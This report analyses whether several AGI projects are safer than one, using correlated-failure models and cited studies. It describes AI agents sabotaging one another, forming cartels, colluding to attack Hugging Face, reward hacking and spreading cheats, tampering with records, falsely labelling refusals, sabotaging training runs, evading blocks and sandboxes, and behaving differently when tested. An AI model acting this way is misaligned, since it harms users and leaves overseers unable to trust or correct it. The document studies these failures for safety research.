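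If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of building an aligned system, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds and an 8% chance that at least two do. A single project has a 10% chance. Five projects are therefore safer than one if a single aligned system can protect humanity against four misaligned ones, but slightly more dangerous if it takes two.

The strategy-stealing assumption is the best support for the argument. If aligned AIs with a tenth of the power could keep a tenth of the future, the choice would be between a guaranteed tenth and a 10% chance of everything. The average share is the same, but most people would prefer the guarantee because a tenth of the future is plenty for humanity to survive on. However, the guarantee holds only if the misaligned majority leaves that tenth alone.

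The thought experiment compares one surviving AGI with many, which isn't the same as comparing one project with many. If there are five projects and the first AGI disables the rest, that AGI still has a 10% chance of being aligned, and the chance may be lower if aligning a system slows its developer down. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and that gambling on one AGI could be safer if such wars are likely.

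They also conclude that adding projects may not make people safer overall, even though it makes domination by one AGI less likely. Their thought experiment begins after somebody has built power-seeking AGIs, but before that point, more projects make it harder for humanity to agree never to build such systems, and harder to detect and disable the dangerous ones. They are more confident in measures that don't require extra projects, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically.

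### Whether AIs would check one another or join forces

The argument that having many AGIs is safer relies on the others opposing a misaligned one. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post, contrasts two views on whether they would. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects many equally powerful AGIs to cooperate well enough to act as one. Others hope for checks and balances like those in the US constitution, which, according to the post, depend on politicians having only a limited ability to collude.

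Some people propose rewarding one misaligned system for supervising another and reporting its misconduct, since systems whose goals differ from ours probably have goals that differ from one another's too. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this proposal but argues that the systems would side with each other instead. They would share at least one interest, which is preventing people from shutting them down. An alliance might be harder to form between systems from different companies, because neither system could inspect the other's inner workings to check that it would keep its promises, although each company can inspect its own system.

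Competition between misaligned systems could be dangerous even without an alliance. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that one misaligned AGI might move against humans early to gain resources before its rival does. The paper formally models only one AGI and describes a contest among several as difficult to formalise.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful about rivalry. It argues that a misaligned AI with an enormous advantage in strength would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, and it distinguishes an AI that must compete with others for human output from one that has no rivals. An AI that could lose people's work to a competitor has some reason to treat them well. But this reason disappears if machines can produce everything more cheaply without people, which is a real possibility once AGI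 exists.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an aligned AI might not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. A company might, for instance, let its AI act with less and less human approval because a rival's AI needs none. If so, a group of five systems that starts with two aligned ones may later have fewer.

Current AI agents provide some evidence, although they are much weaker than the systems in these arguments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program in three programming languages. None of the copies knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another with increasingly aggressive malware. Yet in 98% of the 120 runs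 with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the copies eventually agreed to a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one copy locking the others out or with no settlement.

The truces were often good for people, because the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. But in a simulated market, Anthropic's agents used the same skill to form a cartel. Groups of three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. So agents with conflicting goals can reach agreement quickly, and whether people benefit depends on what they agree to. Claude models played every part in these experiments, so the results are only weak evidence about systems from different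 developers.

A real incident gives less reason to expect AIs to police each other. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found that some agents took their peers' actions as a reason to continue, and found no evidence so far that any tried to report or stop the others. But the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the incident doesn't show how a well-behaved system would have reacted.

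Developers may be making collusion more likely by training agents to work together on tasks too large for any one of them. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that this training will produce loyalty to the group, and that it is unnatural to expect AIs to cooperate with us but not with each other. One reader objected that collusion means a secret agreement, so developers could train agents not to make secret agreements. The reply was that OpenAI's agents had rarely tried to hide from humans, and a rule against secrecy wouldn't have covered what they did.

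It isn't clear that AIs are especially loyal to other AIs. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported that models sometimes protect another model from shutdown, but in a replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, models protected human colleagues about as much.

Training agents to be less cooperative has its own dangers. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business after Anthropic trained it to resist manipulation by other agents. An agent that ignores its peers is harder to recruit into a conspiracy, but it may be more willing to fight and less willing to accept correction from people.

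Anderson recommends monitoring each agent with a different model, ideally from a different family. Having several developers makes this easier, and a company can use a competitor's model as a monitor long before anyone builds AGI. But if both developers used the same flawed training method, the monitor could fail along with the system it monitors.

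## How shared causes of failure shrink the benefit

The figure of 0.672 for five projects at p = 0.2 assumes that their failures are independent. Real developers' failures are probably correlated, because developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train their models in much the same way. If one of them built a misaligned system, we should worry more about the rest.

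Closing one of two projects prevents fewer catastrophes if both tend to fail in the same futures. Suppose that in 100 possible futures, project A fails in 20 and project B fails in 20 (as before, the probabilities are illustrative, not estimates). If the failures are independent, B fails in a fifth of the 20 futures where A fails, so both fail in 4 and at least one fails in 20 + 20 − 4 = 36. Closing B leaves only the 20 futures where A fails, so it prevents a catastrophe in 16. If every failure comes from a flaw in a method that both projects use, they fail in the same 20 futures, and closing B prevents no catastrophes.

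### A formula for shared causes

Most cases will lie between these extremes. Let c be the probability of a shared cause, meaning a circumstance that would make every project fail. If there is no shared cause, each project may still fail for reasons peculiar to it, with probability r, independently of the others. A project succeeds only if it escapes both dangers, so

1 − p = (1 − c)(1 − r).

For all n projects to succeed, the shared cause must be absent, which has probability 1 − c, and each project must also escape its own problems, which has probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

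1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)^n.

Each extra project adds only its own separate risk, because the shared cause counts once however many projects there are. Suppose each project has a risk p of 0.2, and the shared cause has a probability c of 0.1. Then 1 − r is 0.8/0.9, so each project's separate risk r is about 0.11, and five projects have a combined risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.889^5, or 0.50. If c is 0.2, the shared cause accounts for all the risk, and the combined risk is 0.2 for any number of projects. Merging five projects into one lowers the risk by 0.47 if failures are independent and by 0.30 if c is 0.1, but doesn't lower it if c is 0.2.

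Correlation between failures also affects the chance that aligned systems will contain misaligned ones. The table keeps p at 0.2 for each of five projects and applies the three rules for how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe.

| Shared cause, c | Own risk, r | Any failure is fatal | A majority must fail | All must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.672 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 0.598 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
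| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.501 | 0.110 | 0.100 |
| 0.15 | 0.059 | 0.372 | 0.152 | 0.150 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

As c rises, five projects become less dangerous if any failure is fatal and more dangerous if several must fail. When c reaches 0.2, all three rules give the risk of a single project. Correlation therefore weakens both the case for merging projects and the case for relying on rivals. If all five must fail, a shared cause with a probability of only 0.1 raises the risk from 0.0003 to 0.1, because it leaves no aligned system to counter the misaligned ones. Neither mergers nor extra rivals can bring the risk below c, so reducing it further would require better methods or a decision not to build AGI.

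Trying different alignment methods can therefore raise the risk. If one failure is enough and p stays at 0.2, five projects with unrelated methods are more than three times as dangerous as five that share all their flaws. Variety is still worth having if aligned systems can protect people from misaligned ones, or if it helps someone find a better method that others adopt.

Developers may also share a flaw with some rivals but not all. Suppose each of the five projects has a 0.2 chance of failing, and three of them use a method with a 0.1 chance of a fatal flaw. If all other causes of failure are independent and any failure is fatal, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.889^3 × 0.8^2, or about 0.60.

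### What might make every project fail

Developers' current training methods are an obvious candidate for a shared cause of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a system that pretends to be aligned during training. The cheap techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses. These techniques include training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if a system applies what it learned in alignment training to new situations in a dangerous way.

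Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument, not experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. It gives a reason not to set c at zero, but no value for c. More expensive techniques avoid many of the common weaknesses, but a company that fears falling behind has a reason not to pay for them.

Their main concern was layers of protection around one system, where variety helps because every layer must fail before any harm is done. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail together, they are no better than one. A developer can therefore want very different safeguards inside its own project even if differences between projects add to the total risk.

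Shared data can have the same effect as shared methods. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider someone who applies to several banks for a loan. If all the banks trained their models on data that left out a rare group of creditworthy people, every bank may reject the same applicant. Applying to several banks then improves the applicant's chances little, and retraining the models on the same data will hardly help. But if a model's mistake came from random choices during training, another run might get the answer right. Mistakes from the data behave like c, and mistakes from the randomness of a single run behave like r.

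### Uncertainty about difficulty acts as correlation

Even projects with no methods, staff or data in common could fail together if alignment turned out to be harder than people thought. Suppose p is the same for every project and is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.9, and that projects fail independently once p is fixed. Any one project then has an average risk of 0.455. The chance that at least one of five projects fails is 0.05 if alignment is easy and over 0.9999 if it is hard, which averages 0.52. Putting the average of 0.455 into the simple formula gives 0.95. Based on that formula, we would expect merging five projects into one to cut the risk by 50 percentage points, when it would really cut it by 7.

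*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that separately written computer programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally difficult. The paper illustrates this with two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent.

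The extra 0.01 is the variance of the probability of tails, a measure of how widely that probability is spread around its average. In general, the chance that two projects both fail is the square of the average p plus the variance of p. In the alignment example, that is 0.207 + 0.198, or 0.405, almost double the 0.207 we would get if the failures were independent.

How much this matters depends on how uncertain we are about p. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the total risk from five projects is 0.62, not far below the 0.672 for a known p of 0.2. The effect is much larger when the uncertainty is wide. Someone who thinks alignment will turn out to be either very easy or nearly impossible expects merging to do little in either case, even though their average p is near the middle, where merging helps most.

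Uncertainty also makes the first project's result informative. If p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.9 and the first project succeeds, alignment is probably easy, and the second project's risk falls from 0.455 to about 0.09. If the first project fails, the second one's risk rises to 0.89. This would be a reason to let one project go first while the others wait, if somebody could tell whether it had succeeded. A system that only pretended to be aligned would also look like a success.

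### Common-cause failures in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with the backup pumps, valves and sensors that protect a reactor. Since the 1970s they have used the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that also disable all its duplicates. Suppose each of two pumps fails one time in a thousand when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million. If β is 0.1, a common cause disables both one time in ten thousand, which is about a hundred times as often. Adding a third pump of the same kind barely helps.

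In the notation used for AI projects, c = βp, so if c is 0.1 and p is 0.2, β is 0.5. Engineers usually set the independent part of the risk at (1 − β)p, which ignores the small chance that a component has both kinds of failure at once.

A reactor can survive if one pump works, so shared causes of failure only make it less safe. For AGI projects, we may also need to know the chance that at least one fails, and in the pump example a β of 0.1 lowers that chance only from about 0.0020 to 0.0019. When each failure is rare, a modest shared cause barely changes the chance that at least one project fails but greatly raises the chance that they all do.

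Modelling common causes has become standard practice in many industries, according to O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. The alpha-factor model, one of the most widely used successors to the beta-factor model, can also represent causes that disable only some of the duplicates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports it with a database of past common-cause failures. Nobody has such a database for AGI projects, so any value of c is a guess.

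Pumps have an advantage over AI systems because they wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study of duplicate programs, points out that physical wear makes hardware failures somewhat independent, which can't be assumed for failures caused by design faults. A hidden flaw in a training method is much more like a design fault than like physical wear.

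### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Some computer scientists hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each answer. This is called N-version programming, and its most optimistic predictions assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption.

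Knight and Leveson recruited 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. To qualify, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not weed out mistakes that many students had made. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and checked the results against a trusted reference program.

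The programs were reliable, with six never failing and an average of about 700 failures per program on the million inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

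In a preliminary analysis, every common fault turned up at both universities, so the students had not picked up these mistakes from their classmates. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers off. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee had described, so people make mistakes in the same places even if they never meet.

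In their published counts, at least one program failed on about 16,500 inputs, only 13% fewer than if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three programs that voted had an average failure rate of 0.00004, much better than the 0.0007 of a single program but nearly forty times the rate expected if failures were independent. If AGI projects failed in this pattern, the argument for merging them would lose little, because the chance of at least one failure would be only slightly lower than under independence. Relying on rivals would still help, but far less than you would expect from multiplying their separate risks.

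Algirdas Avizienis, who championed N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that more disciplined development and better testing would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, citing a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities that also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. They added that in another study, even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. This is probably because testers overlook the same things as programmers. Outside evaluators of an AI system could have the same problem if they learned what to look for from the researchers who built it.

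In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the original specification and combined 23 models from several companies with three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the qualifying tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs from different companies' agents, or in different languages, failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

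Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group failed more than 419 times, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

### How far the comparison with AI projects goes

The students in these experiments worked separately and still made the same mistakes, so secrecy between companies does not make their failures independent. If anything, AI developers have more in common than the students did, because researchers move between companies and take their methods with them.

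The comparison is weaker on what happens after a failure. When a faulty program gives a wrong answer, the vote overrules it. Several AGIs would have no such mechanism, and a misaligned one might sabotage or recruit the others, so that one failure causes more. The shared-cause formula leaves this out because it treats c as something that affects all the projects from outside. This kind of spread does not change the chance that at least one project fails, but it makes it more likely that most or all of them do.

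Developers can also learn from one another's failures, unlike the programs in the experiments, which could not change once testing began. Wyman and Johnson explain in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that reactor hardware failures with a common cause are often spread out over time, which has helped operators cope with them, whereas identical software could cause every backup to fail at once. A flaw shared by several AGI projects would be less dangerous if it caused a survivable failure in one project months before the others finished.

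The hardest difference to get around is the number of trials. Knight and Leveson could count failures over a million trials, but there may be only a handful of attempts to build AGI, and there may be no more after the first failure. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even for ordinary software, experiments cannot establish independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Evidence about c therefore has to come from weaker systems, for example from how often today's language models make the same mistakes.

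## How alike different developers' systems are in their failures

Until someone builds AGI, nobody can measure c, the probability of a shared cause that would make every project fail. But researchers can measure how often today's models from different developers fail together. Some have studied ordinary mistakes, such as wrong exam answers, and others have studied misconduct, such as cheating and sabotage.

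### What makes developers alike

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers described in 2017. Developers train them on much of the same public internet data, then on human ratings and tasks that a computer can grade. Techniques also spread between laboratories through published papers and researchers who change employers.

Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which can pass on habits that nobody chose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless example at OpenAI, which wanted to give a model a nerdy personality. Its automatic scoring system gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained newer models on some of those answers, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins. A developer that trained on a rival's outputs could pick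 up a more dangerous habit the same way.

Shared tests can also make different developers' systems alike in their failures. Anthropic built Petri, a program that uses one AI model to put another through invented scenarios and look for misbehaviour. Anthropic let anyone use the program and later handed it to a non-profit, Meridian Labs, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. A shared test helps every developer find the failures it covers, but if they all rely on it, none of them will find the failures it misses.

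### Shared mistakes on exam questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary mistakes. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions.

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

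Models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. On Helm, accuracy made a bigger difference than sharing a developer. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two average models. As developers' models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

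Some developers may also have more in common than outsiders know. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

In a simulation of hiring, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none, about 60 times the share predicted by multiplying the separate rejection rates. Shared mistakes explain only part of this difference, because some of these applicants were presumably weak and some firms would have picked the same model.

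None of these figures estimates c. Kim and colleagues mainly measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For AGI, we need to know how often two projects both fail, even if their systems end up with different unintended goals.

### How much agreement to expect

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards and found that how similar models appear depends heavily on the baseline we compare them with. Their main objection was that models will fail together simply because some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for computer programs.

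Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. After they adjusted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

Their other experiment gave a reason to distrust that result. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training data. The method had attributed every mistake the models shared to the difficulty of the question. The similarity reappeared as they added other developers' models. If all the leading models are alike, a study of those models could make the same error, and Jo and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened with Helm.

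Projects may fail together because they are alike or because the problem is hard. The reason makes little difference when calculating how consolidation affects risk, but it matters more when trying to lower c by encouraging different approaches. Variety can help if the failures come from a habit that developers picked up from one another, but it helps much less if alignment is too hard for all of them.

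Models from different developers also make similar errors when they predict events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

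Suppose that five AGI projects each have an illustrative risk p of 0.2, and that the correlation between any two projects' failures is 0.77. The chance that two given projects both fail is then p² + 0.77 × p(1 − p), or 0.163. This gives a c of about 0.16 in the shared-cause formula, and a 0.34 chance that at least one of the five fails. With a correlation of 0.2, as among human forecasters, c would be about 0.05 and the chance of at least one failure would be 0.60.

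The models probably have less in common than the figure of 0.77 suggests. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they share is not knowing the answers, because both are too high when the answer is "no" and too low when it is "yes".

Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures could all contribute to the similarity in the models' errors, but did not test these explanations separately. The models may also have learned some of their biases from people, since on questions from before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87). However, this comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

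### The same misconduct tests on several developers' models

Exam mistakes are only indirect evidence about misalignment, because a model can give a wrong answer when it lacks knowledge. Tests of misconduct are more direct evidence. In 2025, Anthropic used Petri to test 14 frontier models in 111 scenarios. Scores for deceiving users were low, but they ranged from about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

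Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios and used judges from three developers. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results. Newer models generally behaved better than their predecessors. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, managers overrule an AI research assistant's objection to a planned training run. In another, the founder of a failed company wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, a model has to label transcripts in which another AI refused an unethical order, after being warned that an accurate label will help train future models not to refuse.

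The table shows how often each developer's models misbehaved, with a range where the researchers tested several models. They ran each workplace scenario 20 times per model and the labelling test 90 times.

| Developer | Secretly sabotaged the training run | Openly interfered without permission | Tampered with company records | Gave false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 10–65% | 0–40% | 62–86% |
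| OpenAI | 0% | 25–35% | 65–85% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0–55% | 40% | 0–65% | 1% |
| xAI | 0% | 15% | 95% | not reported |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 40% | 100% | 12% |
| Moonshot AI | 5% | 50% | 85% | 14% |

The 13 models in the fraud scenario tampered with records in 46% of runs on average, but individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. Google's models alone ranged from 0% to 65%, so knowing who developed a model is a poor guide to how it will behave.

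For every kind of misconduct in the table, at least one developer's model misbehaved in more than half of its runs. This is a bad sign if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, because each extra developer may bring a weakness that the others lack. The results are more encouraging if well-behaved systems can restrain the rest, since four of the six developers had no model that secretly sabotaged the training run.

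Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank developers. They refined the sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for the labelling test they chose transcripts showing refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. A model that did well might fail in a scenario designed around its weaknesses, so some of the variation between models may come from how the researchers designed the tests.

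The labelling results support Anderson's advice to monitor each agent with a different developer's model. In a longer version of the test, where the model conducted a whole audit before labelling the other AI's behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a false label in all ten runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overrated weaker models that made the same mistakes as they did, especially models from the same family. A monitor from another developer should therefore catch more, although it will still miss the mistakes both models make.

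Cheating on tests is more common across developers than secret sabotage. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Rogero gives examples from several companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one programming test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on a set of software tasks. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands, its agents tried to get around the block by using other commands.

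These companies all use training that rewards high scores, and a model that cheats successfully during training becomes more likely to cheat again. This is a plausible shared cause of cheating, although it does not affect every model equally. In games from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cheated, and a model that had cheated once nearly always cheated again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not cheat. But Rogero notes that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder ones, so easy tests could make developers' systems look more different than they are.

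### Similar incidents at separate companies

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 grew out of attempts to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found during six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while it tested their hacking skills, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack.

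Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They tried to fool the automatic scorer instead, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

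OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing how well their models could hack, in environments that were less secure than the companies believed. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, while Anthropic's models had an internet connection that should not have been there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent tests inside the company's own sandbox, or sealed test environment, found no model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems, but did find models taking advantage of configuration mistakes.

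Other developers may also have trouble containing their agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. But two incidents are too few to estimate how often this happens, and we know about them only because both companies investigated and published what they found.

We also shouldn't count the attack on Hugging Face as hundreds of independent failures. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), one internal model was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents also shared methods and assigned one another work, so after a few decided to cheat, many more soon became involved.

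### Cheating that spreads between systems

Systems can also fail together because one influences another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents from getting around the tests. An agent could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

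Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared file showing each member's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the shared file was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced most of this cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

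Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Cheating could also carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on their next problem, compared with 32% of the time for agents that had started with an empty file.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated.

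The other OpenAI models that Vaid tested also copied accepted cheats, as did two small open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found almost the reverse with earlier models, including an Anthropic model that did not resist this kind of influence. They trained small open-weight models until the models cheated, then showed the resulting code to other developers' models. One cheat used a configuration file that made failed tests look like passes. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 76%, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%.

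Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to copy a cheat that stopped the test program early, using it 19% of the time. So a model that rarely copies one cheat may still copy another, and a cheat can pass from one developer's system to a rival's even if the two share no training.

Even a moderate spread of failures from one system to others could remove most of the protection that aligned rivals might offer. With five independent projects, each at an illustrative 0.2 risk of failure, the chance that a majority fail is 0.058. If any failure gives each remaining system a 50% chance of failing too, the chance of a majority failing rises to 0.52, while the chance of at least one failure stays at 0.672.

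The spread of cheating that Vaid observed depended on agents reading one another's work. New agents that received only their predecessor's notes cheated on the next problem 39% of the time, not much above the 32% for agents whose predecessor had never seen a cheat. Companies that keep their agents' work apart should therefore be fairly well protected, but not if their agents work on the same software or share records. Merging projects would not remove the danger, since a single developer can run thousands of agents that read one another's code.

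### What this means for far more capable systems

None of these experiments involved a system that could cause a global catastrophe, and we can't assume that AGIs will fail together as often as today's models do. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that errors become more alike as models improve. But Rogero found conflicting studies on whether more capable models cheat more.

Fixing the failures that developers find could also change how alike the remaining ones are. Suppose that each project's total risk p is 0.2 and the chance c of a flaw shared by all projects is 0.05. Each project's separate risk r, if there is no shared flaw, is then about 0.16. If better tests let developers remove nine-tenths of that separate risk but miss the shared flaw, p falls to 0.065, and the shared flaw accounts for over three-quarters of it. The risk that at least one of five projects fails drops from 0.60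 to 0.12, and merging the five into one would then lower it by only another 0.06. If the tests found the shared flaw instead, the remaining failures would be more independent.

Models that recognise tests make the current evidence harder to interpret. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. In another experiment that Lynch and colleagues describe, researchers suppressed internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. If future systems can recognise every test and behave well until it ends, all developers could get good results even though their systems share the same dangerous flaw.

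Today's developers share enough data, methods and bad habits that their systems' failures are probably not independent, but the same tests produce such different results that a single shared flaw probably doesn't explain everything. With p at 0.2, values of c from 0.05 to 0.15 would span much of the range between these extremes. Merging five projects into one would then lower the risk by 40 percentage points if c is 0.05 and by 17 if c is 0.15. These values are illustrative, since we can't determine c for AGI from experiments on today's models.

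## How rivalry and differing judgement raise the risk of each attempt

The worked examples so far have kept p, each project's probability of failure, the same regardless of n, the number of projects. But a developer that fears losing to a rival may spend less time testing its system, in which case p rises with n. If a developer working alone would run a 5% risk and each of five hurried rivals runs a 10% risk (both figures are illustrative), the chance that at least one of the five fails is 41%. It would be 23% if rivalry didn't affect how careful they were.

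Extra developers can raise the risk even when nobody is in a hurry. If each developer decides for itself whether a system is safe enough to run, a single overoptimistic developer could run a dangerous system, and a larger group is more likely to include such a developer.

### A model of corner-cutting

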